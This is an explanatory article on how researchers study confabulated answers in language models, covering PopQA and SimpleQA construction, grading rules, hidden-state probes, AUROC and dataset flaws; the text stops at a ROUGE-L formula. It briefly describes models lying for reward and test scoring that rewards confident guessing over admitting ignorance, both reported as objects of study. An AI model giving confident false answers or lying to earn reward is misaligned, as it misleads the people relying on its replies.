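# Confabulated and correct answers to factual questions as data for studying hallucination in language models

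## What is compared: confident wrong answers, correct answers and refusals

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A common way to study them is to ask one model thousands of short factual questions, many about little-known people and works, and sort the replies into correct answers, confident wrong answers and refusals. Researchers then compare the text of the replies in each group, and the numbers the model computed while producing them, to try to find out why some answers were false.

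### Five replies to one question

"What is Dominick Bellizzi's occupation?" comes from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions which its makers, according to akariasai's *Dataset Card for PopQA*, generated by template from the database Wikidata. Bellizzi was a jockey, and an obscure one. *ballast evalsets*, a collection on the site Hugging Face that copies questions from PopQA and elsewhere, gives him 97 Wikipedia page views a month. It lists a single acceptable reply, "jockey". Researchers call this stored reply the gold answer. Suppose someone puts the question to a model five times and gets these replies:

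- "Jockey."
- "Dominick Bellizzi was an American composer."
- "He worked in horse racing."
- "He may have been a boxer, but I'm not sure."
- "I don't know who that is."

If a model is asked for the occupation of a person who was a jockey, "Jockey" is a correct answer. "An American composer" is a confabulation, which is a wrong answer stated as fact, with no hedge or admission of ignorance. "I don't know who that is" is a refusal. Here, "refusal" means declining for lack of knowledge, not declining a harmful request such as how to build a bomb. Any reply that is not a refusal counts as an attempted answer.

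Published graders, meaning the rules, people or models that mark the replies, differ on how to classify the remaining two, the horse racing and the boxer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with three grades. Under its definitions, "horse racing" counts as not attempted, because it neither gives the full gold answer nor contradicts it. Under the grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), it would most likely be incorrect, since it does not match, imply or cover "jockey". *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. The prompt in *Cortex* (2026) lists incomplete answers under incorrect but very vague ones under not attempted, so "horse racing" could receive either grade.

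Wei and colleagues mark an answer that contradicts the gold answer as incorrect even when the model hedges, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* tells its grader to treat even random guesses as attempts. But *Cortex* groups expressions of uncertainty with refusals. Correct answers are usually still accepted when hedged. For example, the template in *SealQA* (2025) accepts a reply that names Barack Obama's daughters and adds that the speaker would have to double check. The "incorrect" column of a SimpleQA-style table therefore includes hedged errors as well as confabulations, and anyone who wants only the confabulations has to remove the hedged errors.

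A grader may label one false reply a refusal and another a wrong answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B who was Treasury Secretary in the second Trump administration in January 2025. The model replied that there was no Secretary of the Treasury, and the grader marked this as a refusal. Asked about Ridley Scott's 2024 sequel to *Gladiator*, the same model denied that such a film existed, and the grader marked this as wrong.

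The group of correct answers is mixed too, because some are lucky guesses. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, the philosopher Bernecker (2017) argues that a memory is a confabulation when it lacks a proper causal link to the past, so a confabulation can be true by luck. Similarly, a model that answers "politician" whenever it has nothing to go on will be right about George Rankin, another little-known person in *ballast evalsets*, and about many of the people listed near him.

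### Why researchers want many short questions

A long answer may contain dozens of claims that each need checking. Wei and colleagues avoided this by allowing only questions with one indisputable answer. Their question writers had to ask in which *city* Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "where" could be answered with either Chicago or a law firm. Questions like these are quick to run and fairly easy to mark. But, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how far findings about short answers apply to long ones.

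The other attraction is that one model yields both successes and failures. Kazei put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B and got 235 correct answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. Because one model produced them all, differences between the groups can't come from differences between models, but they can still come from the questions. Controlling for the questions means dividing the sample into increasingly narrow strata, which quickly become small, so the sample size matters. Kazei had 153 obscure questions about older events, and the model got 51 of them right. When he trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones within that stratum, its accuracy varied between test batches with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, which was larger than many of the effects he was looking for.

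### Where the words come from

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) recount in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that in machine learning the word first meant filling in details that the input did not support, sometimes as a fault and sometimes on purpose. Researchers then often used it for text that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source, and it now covers almost any factual error.

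In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, a short opinion piece in *PLOS Digital Health*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) object to the term "hallucination" because a language model has no senses and so cannot perceive something that isn't there. They prefer "confabulation", a term from neurology and psychiatry for producing false details without recognising them as false. The review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces it to Korsakoff, who described it in patients with amnesia, and to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 distinguished dream-like, spontaneous confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment" that fill a gap in memory. Clinicians now distinguish spontaneous confabulation from provoked confabulation, which *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes as a response to a direct question.

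*Stranger than Fiction* describes a patient, Henry, whose memory is impaired by frontal brain damage. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but it has been thirty years. When asked how he can then have four children, he says that he adopted them, which is also false. He is sincere in both answers. It is easy to see why people who had watched a chatbot invent a biography, and then invent support for it, called this confabulation.

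Still, the clinical term fits language models only loosely. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, memory confabulations concern the patient's own past or plans, whereas PopQA does not ask a model about itself. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* reports a closer case, a woman whose confabulation extended to general knowledge. Even there, only the behaviour is similar, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* points out that the mechanisms have little in common. Smith and colleagues ran no experiment. They argue for a better metaphor, which is useful but does not explain any errors.

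Kazei carries part of the clinical meaning over to models, defining confabulation as reconstruction that the model "does not recognize as wrong". This is a problem because researchers are still trying to find out whether anything inside a model registers that an answer is wrong, and that question should not be settled by definition. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025), a set of true and falsified scientific answers, defines confabulation by the output alone, as text that is fluent, plausible in its context and factually incorrect.

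Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the chance element in a model's choice of words). In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word in the same way.

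These definitions cover different replies. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so its answers were clearly arbitrary. In Kazei's data, Qwen3-1.7B named Theodore Roosevelt as the 27th US president instead of Taft. This is a confabulation in the broad sense, but we can't tell from the data whether it is one in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because Kazei had the model always choose its most probable next word, which produces the same reply each time a question is asked.

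### Lies, supplied documents and bad reasoning

Other failures can produce the same false answer. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish lying, in which a model produces a falsehood in pursuit of a reward. A single reply of "composer" would not be enough to identify lying, because one would also need some sign that the model gives the right answer when the incentives change.

In many studies, researchers give the model a document and check whether its answer agrees with the document. Wang and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness and distinguish it from factuality. An answer can have one without the other: if the document wrongly describes Bellizzi as a horse trainer and the model answers "jockey", the answer is correct but unfaithful.

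Reasoning errors are different again, because missing facts can't explain them. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, which the model could get by counting the letters in the question.

### Two separate questions

A model that says Bellizzi was a composer has failed to produce the correct answer, "jockey", and has also answered when it could have said "I don't know". These two failures need separate explanations. Researchers can study the first by comparing wrong answers with correct ones, and the second by comparing wrong answers with refusals.

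Kalai and colleagues tie wrong answers and refusals to different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. The later stage, post-training, could teach it to decline in such cases. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *q* of being right then earns *q* points on average, and declining earns zero, so even a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance scores better on average than declining. Penalizing wrong answers can make declining the better choice. Wei and colleagues discuss a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer,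 under which a guess earns *q* − 9(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when *q* exceeds 0.9.

The two behaviours can differ widely in SimpleQA results. The figures are percentages of all questions, for models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | Wei and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | Wei and colleagues |
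| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | OpenAI |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | OpenAI |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku both got fewer than one question in ten right, yet one produced more than four times as many wrong answers as the other. The two OpenAI models at the bottom are almost level on correct answers, and o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors. Anyone who looked only at correct answers would think the models in each pair much alike. (The share of correct answers is itself a rough guide to what a model has learned, since it includes lucky guesses and leaves out facts that a cautious model could have given.)

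### How researchers look inside the model

These studies use closed-book questions, which the model must answer from what training left in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The model receives only a question, such as "What is Dominick Bellizzi's occupation?", without a search engine or encyclopedia page, so a bad search result cannot cause a wrong answer.

As the model processes the question, it computes a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at each layer for each word or piece of a word. In Qwen3-1.7B this vector has 2,048 entries. Kazei recorded it at the last position of the prompt, just before the model produced the first word of its reply, whether that reply was "jockey", "composer" or a refusal.

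A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from the hidden state. For example, if a state has only two entries, 0.8 and −0.5, and the probe has learned the weights 2 and 1, the score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.1. The logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.1), converts this score to a probability of 0.75 that the answer will be wrong. Real probes work the same way with more entries. The researcher fits the weights on some of the questions and tests them on the rest.

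A successful probe shows that the hidden state carries information about the label, but not that the model uses it. Kazei therefore also took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had refused and pushed the hidden state away from refusal, along a direction that a probe had found. Under the strongest push, 77% of the refusals turned into wrong answers and 17% stayed refusals, so hardly any had replaced a correct answer. Of 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, 93% stayed correct under the same push. This fits the idea that a model's tendency to refuse is separate from its ability to answer correctly, but the result comes from one small model in a single-author preprint. In Gemma 2 2B, most refusals survived gentler pushes.

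Researchers often measure how well a probe or other detector works by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a detector of wrong answers, this is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Suppose it gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

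A detector's score means little unless the reader knows which groups were compared. Kazei reports 0.944 for a probe that separates refusals from wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.687 for a classifier that predicts from the final hidden state whether an answer is wrong, and 0.790 for their own method, semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the answer varies between runs. Kazei's higher score does not show that his probe is the best hallucination detector of the three, because a probe can be very good at predicting refusals without being able to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

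## How PopQA and similar question sets are built

Alex Mallen, Akari Asai and colleagues introduced PopQA in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They wanted to predict from a question alone whether a model would know the answer, so that a system could search Wikipedia only when necessary. They needed many questions about obscure subjects, a label for the type of fact each question asked about, and a measure of how well known its subject was. Natural Questions, a popular set at the time, had mostly famous subjects, and its varied wording made the type of fact hard to identify.

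### One fact, from database to question

Wikidata stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The triple behind the question about George Rankin, the little-known politician mentioned above, is (George Rankin, occupation, politician). It became a PopQA item in four steps:

1. Mallen and colleagues drew the triple from Wikidata, along with thousands of others from 16 relations.
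2. They put the subject into the one template they had written for that relation, "What is [subject]'s occupation?"
3. They collected every object that Wikidata lists for the same subject and relation, with its alternative names. For Rankin the only object is "politician", and the alternatives include "political leader" and "political figure".
4. They looked up the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which they call its popularity. Rankin's page has 142.

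The other relations are place of birth, genre, father, mother, country, producer, director, screenwriter, composer, author, colour, religion, sport, capital, and "capital of".

Most entities in Wikidata are obscure, so the first step favored frequently mentioned subjects to avoid having too few famous ones. A triple passed only if *f* > exp(8*R* − 6), where *R* is a random number between 0 and 1 and *f* is how often the subject's names appear in an 800 MB sample of C4, a large collection of web text. This means a triple passed with probability (ln *f* + 6)/8, up to a maximum of 1. If *f* is a raw count, a triple never passed if its subject's names were absent from the sample, passed three times in four if they appeared once, and always passed if they appeared at least eight times. Mallen and colleagues stopped adding triples to a relation once it had 2,000.

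This rule counts strings of letters, so it doesn't distinguish a film called *Gold* from the metal. An obscure work passes easily if its title is an everyday word. That probably helps explain questions like "Who was the producer of Escape?", which is about a 1930 film with 198 monthly views, and "Who is the author of Shadow?", about a Bob Woodward book with 166. The template leaves out the year and the type of work, so the model has to guess which *Escape* is meant. When Mallen and colleagues asked GPT-3 "In what country is Pierre?", it answered France, but the question was about the city in South Dakota.

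Names of people cause the same problem. PopQA asks for George Rankin's occupation, and *msa popqa qa with ids*, a copy of PopQA with supporting passages, identifies him as George James Rankin (1887–1957), an Australian soldier and politician. But in *popqa retrieval top20*, which pairs each PopQA question with search results, one search method ranks Sir George Claus Rankin, a British judge in India, first. A model that answers "judge" gets the question wrong, even if it has correctly remembered Sir George.

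The gold answers also depend on what Wikidata's editors entered. For the screenwriter of the 2009 film *The Road*, they entered Joe Penhall and Cormac McCarthy, and either is accepted. For Rankin's occupation, they entered only "politician", so "soldier" counts as wrong although it is true. Occasionally the question template doesn't fit the object. For example, PopQA asks in what city Georg Baumann was born, and the gold answer is "Russian Empire".

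These problems matter more for studying confabulation than they did for Mallen and colleagues' work. A few thousand ambiguous questions would lower every model's score without greatly changing which model does best, or whether models do better on popular subjects. But someone who collects the wrong answers to study their cause will find some that the model didn't make up.

### What the first tests found

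Mallen and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families, ranging from 1.3 billion parameters to well over 100 billion for GPT-3. Each prompt had the form "Q: … A:". For GPT-Neo and OPT, they put 15 solved examples before the question, one from each of the other relations. They counted a reply as correct if it contained a gold answer anywhere, and did not grade refusals separately.

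GPT-3 got 35% of the questions right and GPT-NeoX 20B got 25%. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model got 15%, GPT-NeoX 20B got 16%, and GPT-3 got 19%. Those questions make up over a quarter of the set, so GPT-3 must have scored about 41% on the rest, which means it also failed on most questions about better-known subjects.

Accuracy rose with the logarithm of popularity for almost every relation. The correlation was roughly 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo. A correlation of 0.4 is substantial for single right-or-wrong answers, but the model still got many questions about obscure subjects right and many about famous subjects wrong. These exceptions are useful for comparing correct and wrong answers at the same level of popularity.

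Larger models improved mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 monthly views. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models can reliably learn less popular facts, but that no practical model size would extend this far into the long tail, the many facts about entities that people seldom write about or look up.

### Newer models on rare facts

Researchers still use PopQA for small models. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, report scores from 7.4% to 14.9% for five models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. *KARLA* (2026) uses a subset of 1,399 questions whose subjects have fewer than 100 page views. (*KARLA* gives these as weekly views, but PopQA's figures are monthly.)

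Other collections of rare facts give a better idea of how well large recent models perform. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) has a test with questions such as how many goals Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. The figures are percentages averaged over four runs, except for Gemini 3 Pro, which had one run.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6 | 16.7 | 14.7 |
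| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4 | 18.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 89.7 | 10.3 | 0 |

For the first three, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4 points between runs, so small gaps mean little. Still, these models correctly answered many questions about facts that their testers chose because they appear very rarely on the web.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagree. One is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some websites give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A model failed a question if it gave no accepted answer or added an incorrect one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 failed less than 3% of the questions, but gave every accepted answer only about half the time. Within the Qwen3.5 family,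 the failure rate fell from 81% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 8.5% for the one with 397 billion.

Mallen and colleagues seem to have been too pessimistic about scale, but ElephantBench is easier than its description as a long-tail test suggests. Pan and colleagues took the facts from web pages that a quality filter had rejected, and a badly written page may well contain a common fact. They then kept a question only if they could confirm both answers in authoritative sources such as Wikipedia. A model also needs to give only one of the two answers to avoid failing. We can't infer from this what GPT-5.5 would score on the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, though it would be surprising if the score were still near 19%.

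Studying confabulation requires wrong answers, and stronger models produce fewer of them. At a 10% error rate, PopQA would yield about 1,400 wrong answers, and a fair number of those might result from ambiguous names or incomplete gold answers.

### Questions that a model can guess

Models did well on PopQA's *country* questions, and about as well on obscure places as on famous ones. If they had been recalling facts learned one by one, they should have done better on the famous ones. Mallen and colleagues suggest that models can take two shortcuts instead. They can guess from the name, which often contains a clue, especially to nationality. Where a relation has few possible answers, they can give the most common one, such as "red" for a colour.

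PopQA asks "What sport does Ademar Aparecido Xavier Júnior play?" His Wikipedia page has 67 views a month, but his name looks Brazilian, and football, the obvious guess for a Brazilian athlete, is correct. PopQA also asks about Bryan Schmidt, who plays ice hockey and whose page has 121 views a month. Nothing in his name suggests hockey, and an Argentine footballer has the same name. A model that answers "football" both times gets one right and one wrong. A researcher would then put the two answers in opposite groups and look for a difference in the model's hidden states, although the model may have stored no facts about either man.

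The *occupation*, *author* and *director* questions are harder, and accuracy on them was fairly low. For larger models, accuracy often rose strongly with popularity, as one would expect if correct answers mostly came from memory. Some correct answers will still be lucky guesses, like "politician" for Rankin.

There is a standard correction for guessing. *CLADE* (2026) applies it to a test in which Qwen2.5-0.5B had to pick the disease connected with a drug from five options. On facts missing from the drug's Wikipedia article, the model picked correctly 25.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. If *c* is the score that guessing alone would give, the share of facts the model knows is

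*k* = (accuracy − *c*)/(1 − *c*) = (0.251 − 0.200)/(1 − 0.200) ≈ 0.064,

or about 6%. The formula assumes that a model which doesn't know the answer guesses with success rate *c*. With five options, *c* is easy to work out. PopQA has no options, so a researcher must estimate *c* separately for each relation, for example as the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. Suppose that "football" is right for 60% of the sport questions and a model scores 70%. Then *k* is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 25%, and most of the model's correct answers are guesses.

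The correction gives only a total, so it can't identify which correct answers were guesses. When comparing individual replies, it is safer to leave out the guessable relations, or at least to compare sport questions only with each other.

### Do page views measure what a model has read?

Researchers would ideally measure how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Mallen and colleagues used page views instead, because many developers keep their training text private and because finding every mention of an entity in billions of words takes a lot of computation. They assumed that people look up roughly the same things they write about.

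Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, compared page views with how familiar entities are to the models themselves. They gave each of 22 open models an entity's name without a question and computed the average log-probability of the name's tokens. A higher value means that the name is more familiar to the model. The rank correlation between this score and page views, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.85 for Qwen2.5-32B.

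This is good evidence that page views are far from arbitrary, but it doesn't show how well they work for PopQA. A name can be probable because it consists of ordinary words or belongs to something else. One PopQA question, "What is Paris's occupation?", is about an actor with 126 monthly views, but any model will assign "Paris" a high probability. Abdallah and colleagues also used the names of answer options in multiple-choice questions, which they had chosen to range from famous to obscure. A high rank correlation is easier to get on such a mixture than on a sample of only obscure people.

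Comparisons of popularity measures with counts of mentions in text give mixed results. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 across 525 concepts between a popularity score and the number of mentions in The Pile, a public training corpus. The concepts range from India, with 3.8 million mentions, to some with a few dozen. The well-known video game *Dark Souls* is among the least popular, with 49 mentions, possibly because the count included only its full page title, "Dark Souls (video game)", which few people write. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.35 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Many entities would hardly appear in such a small part of Wikipedia, so the low figure may be partly noise.

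Counting how often an entity occurs in Wikidata seems to be a poor alternative. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares these counts with mentions in Dolma, another public corpus, and finds a rank correlation of about 0.26.

#### What page views leave out

A page can be popular while the particular fact in the question is rare. The page for the film *Big* gets 38,538 views a month, but people write far more about its star, Tom Hanks, than about who produced it. Gottesman and colleagues therefore counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appear in the same piece of text. On questions where the two often appear together, OLMo-2-1B scored 74%, against 13.9% on PopQA as a whole, and Pythia-1.4B scored 67%, against 8.7%. These questions are probably mostly about famous subjects, so co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the gap. The results still show that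 even very small models can answer PopQA questions when the fact appears often enough in their training data.

To count these pairs, Gottesman and colleagues built their own corpus from English Wikipedia and labelled the entities in it, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. If a model's training data is private, nobody outside the company that trained it could make this count.

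*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in training and the probability that a model recalls it. This figure is not directly comparable with Mallen and colleagues' 0.4, so it does not show that fact frequency predicts more than twice as well. A probability of recall has to come from a group of facts, and averaging over a group removes the scatter of single answers that keeps their figure low.

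The form of the name also affects accuracy. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Pythia-12B's accuracy rises both with how often the entity appears in the training data and with how often the exact name in the question appears. So the same model may answer a question differently depending on whether the name is given as "George Rankin" or "George James Rankin".

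PopQA's popularity figure usually refers to the question's subject, but the answer can also be famous or obscure. Two of the answers are Bob Woodward, whose page has 40,488 views a month, and Rudolf Meinert, the director of *The Convicted*, whose page has 140. The works in both questions are obscure, but a model that knows Woodward writes political books can offer him as a well-known candidate. akariasai's dataset description lists page views for both the subject and the object (the answer), so a researcher can easily control for both.

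It is less clear how strongly models favour famous answers. Abdallah and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between choosing correctly and the popularity of the chosen option, in a test where they had made every wrong option more popular than the right one. A correct choice was therefore always the least popular, so even a model choosing at random would have shown a strongly negative correlation. Accuracy is a fairer measure. When they replaced less popular wrong options with more popular ones, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 64.6% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely changed for Llama-3-8B (44.9% to 45.5%). Some models do seem to favour famous names, though much less than the correlation suggests.

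Finally, PopQA is in English and takes its page titles from English Wikipedia. Tolis Voskopoulos was a star in Greece for decades, but his popularity in PopQA is 1,244 views a month. If a model was trained on a lot of Greek text, its training data may mention him far more often than one would expect from that figure. Page views also change over time, as Mallen and colleagues acknowledge, so a figure from 2022 may be out of date for a model trained in 2026.

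### How other datasets choose their questions

EntityQuestions, which Sciavolino and colleagues published in 2021, is the question set most similar to PopQA. It also uses templates to turn Wikidata triples into questions, but it measures how common an entity is by the number of Wikipedia links to it. It has few famous subjects and no identifiers for the entities, and Mallen and colleagues could match only 82% of its questions to a single Wikidata entry. Some of its questions contain the answer, such as one about the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, which is Marseille.

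Quiz enthusiasts wrote the questions in TriviaQA (2017). People also wrote SimpleQA's questions, but Wei and colleagues collected them adversarially, selecting for questions that GPT-4 answered incorrectly. SimpleQA Verified (2025) is a cleaned selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Selected against a model | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Wikidata and 16 templates | No | Many, with page views for each |
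| EntityQuestions | Wikidata and templates | No | Most of the set |
| TriviaQA | Quiz writers | No | Fewer, without labels |
| SimpleQA | Paid question writers | Yes, GPT-4 | Many, without labels |
| SimpleQA Verified | SimpleQA | Yes, through SimpleQA | Many, without labels |

All five question sets are public, with their answers, so a developer may have trained a model on them, deliberately or not. A model can fairly learn from Wikipedia that George Rankin was a politician, since PopQA tests that kind of knowledge. But if the model has seen the PopQA question with its answer, the question becomes easy despite Rankin's 142 page views, and the model's hidden state on it no longer resembles its state on questions about other obscure people. Anyone can make new template questions to avoid this problem by drawing new triples from Wikidata and filling in the same 16 sentences. PreciseWikiQA similarly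 generates new questions from Wikipedia. Replacing the hand-written questions in SimpleQA takes much more work.

If question writers keep only the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, GPT-4 will do badly on the finished set, and so will models that make similar mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's 90.5% rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA therefore doesn't measure how often it is wrong about ordinary facts. The selection also favours questions with faulty gold answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to have failed. If 2% of the draft questions have a wrong gold answer, and GPT-4 is marked wrong on half of the sound questions and nearly all of the faulty ones, the faulty ones make up almost 4% of the finished set.

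## Deciding whether an answer is wrong

Even when the gold answer is sound, a grader has to compare it with the model's reply. A substring grader checks whether the reply contains the exact text of a gold answer, which is how Mallen and colleagues scored PopQA. A similarity grader measures how much the words of the reply and the gold answer overlap, and applies a cut-off. A model grader is another language model, given the question, the gold answer, the reply and marking instructions. All of them reject some true answers and accept some false ones, so any comparison of "wrong" and "correct" replies partly reflects grading errors.

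### True answers that graders reject

"What genre is Gold?" is a PopQA question about a 1934 science fiction film. Its list of accepted answers has ten entries, including "science fiction film", "sci-fi movie" and "scifi", but not "science fiction". A substring grader therefore rejects the correct reply "Science fiction", because it contains none of the ten. The grader also rejects "Sci-fi", because the list has that spelling only in entries that add "film" or "movie".

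Longer lists of accepted answers reduce the number of correct answers marked wrong. *What's in a Name?* (2021) added alternative names from Wikipedia and the database Freebase to the gold answers of three datasets. Measured accuracy rose most on TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are entities. PopQA's answers are also entities, but its lists already include Wikidata's aliases, so they are probably missing fewer alternative names.

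Aliases don't help when a correct answer is missing entirely. William Murray, 1st Earl of Mansfield, was Lord Chief Justice for more than thirty years, but the accepted answers for his occupation are "politician", "political leader", "political figure", "polit." and "pol". The gold answer is true, since he sat in Parliament, but "judge", "lawyer" and "barrister" are also true and are marked wrong. The list is incomplete even for Edgar Allan Poe, whose page gets 287,843 views a month. It includes words for a journalist, a playwright and a poet, but neither "writer" nor "author", so "an American writer" counts as an error unless the reply also mentions his poetry.

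Shared names, like that of the two George Rankins, cause further errors. PopQA's Jim Brown is a radio presenter, not the much better-known American football player. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls such questions knowledge-dependent, because someone who knows only one of the namesakes can't tell from the wording that the question is ambiguous. One of its examples is "What does Billy Preston play?", which has different answers for the basketball player and the musician. The paper doesn't count a question as ambiguous if its different readings have compatible answers. This distinction is useful for PopQA, which asks for the occupation of John Floyd. Several politicians have had that name, and "politician" is right for any of them.

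Differences in precision are harder to settle, because it isn't always clear how precise an answer should be. "Baptist" is an accepted answer for the religion of Northland International University, but not for that of Alderson Broaddus University, where the only gold answer is "American Baptist Churches USA", a Baptist denomination. A reply can also be too precise, for example by naming the city where Georg Baumann was born when the gold answer is "Russian Empire".

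Most of PopQA's relations, such as author and place of birth, concern facts that don't change, but a person's occupation can. Geeling Ng was a fashion model who appeared in David Bowie's "China Girl" video and later went into the restaurant business. For her occupation, PopQA accepts "restaurateur", a variant spelling of it and "gastronomist". A reply based on articles from the 1980s, when she was modelling, would be out of date but not made up.

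Errors in Wikidata itself are hard to spot because a false gold answer looks like any other until somebody checks it. In one borderline case, PopQA accepts only Gary Ross as the producer of the Tom Hanks film *Big*, but the film's credits list James L. Brooks and Robert Greenhut as producers and Ross as a co-producer. A model that answers with Brooks and Greenhut is marked wrong even though its answer matches the credits.

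Two earlier competitions give some idea of how often these problems occur. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) examined 50 questions on which human raters had called an answer definitely correct although it didn't match the gold answer. In 60% of these cases, the answer reworded the gold answer. Another 20% involved an ambiguous reference and 14% a difference in precision, and in 2% (one question) the gold answer was wrong. *MIA 2022 Shared Task* (2022) examined questions in several languages that every competing system had failed. Depending on the language, ambiguity accounted for 3% to 15% of those errors, incomplete gold lists for 1% to 10%, and incorrect gold answers for at most 5%. PopQA has plenty of aliases but gives no context for its names, so it probably has fewer problems with wording and more with ambiguity.

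### False answers that graders accept

Wrong answers can be marked correct when an accepted alias appears inside an unrelated word. Sachiko Kokubu is an actress and model, and her accepted occupations include "sitter" and "poser" as aliases of "model". A language model that calls her a babysitter or a composer is therefore marked correct. Mansfield, Rankin and many other politicians have the alias "pol", so "police officer" is marked correct for all of them.

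Matching only whole words would remove most of these accidental matches, but not all. Scooter Braun is a talent manager, and PopQA accepts "manager" as his occupation, so the wrong answer "hotel manager" would still be marked correct.

A model can also get a match by listing several answers. The Matthew McKay in PopQA is a dentist, and a substring grader would accept the reply that he could be a psychologist, a footballer, a politician or a dentist, even though this tells the reader almost nothing. The right name can also appear in a false sentence. PopQA asks who wrote the screenplay of *Interiors*, and the correct answer is Woody Allen. "Marshall Brickman wrote *Interiors* for Woody Allen" is false, but it contains the correct name. Replies of one or two words are too short for these problems to arise, so substring grading is much riskier with a chatbot that writes a paragraph.

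A programming mistake can have the same effect on a larger scale. The description of akariasai's *PopQA* calls the accepted answers a list, but a user points out on the dataset's discussion page that the file stores them as a string. In Python, a loop over a string goes through it one character at a time, so a grader that looks for each "answer" in the reply would accept any reply about George Rankin that contains a "p", an "o" or an "l". Very high accuracy on obscure people is a sign of this mistake, and converting the string to a list fixes it.

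### Similarity scores depend on length

ROUGE-L, a popular similarity score, comes from research on automatic summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the gold answer, though not necessarily side by side. Dividing the length of this series by the number of words in the reply gives the precision *P*, and dividing it by the number of words in the gold answer gives the recall *R*. The score is

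*F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

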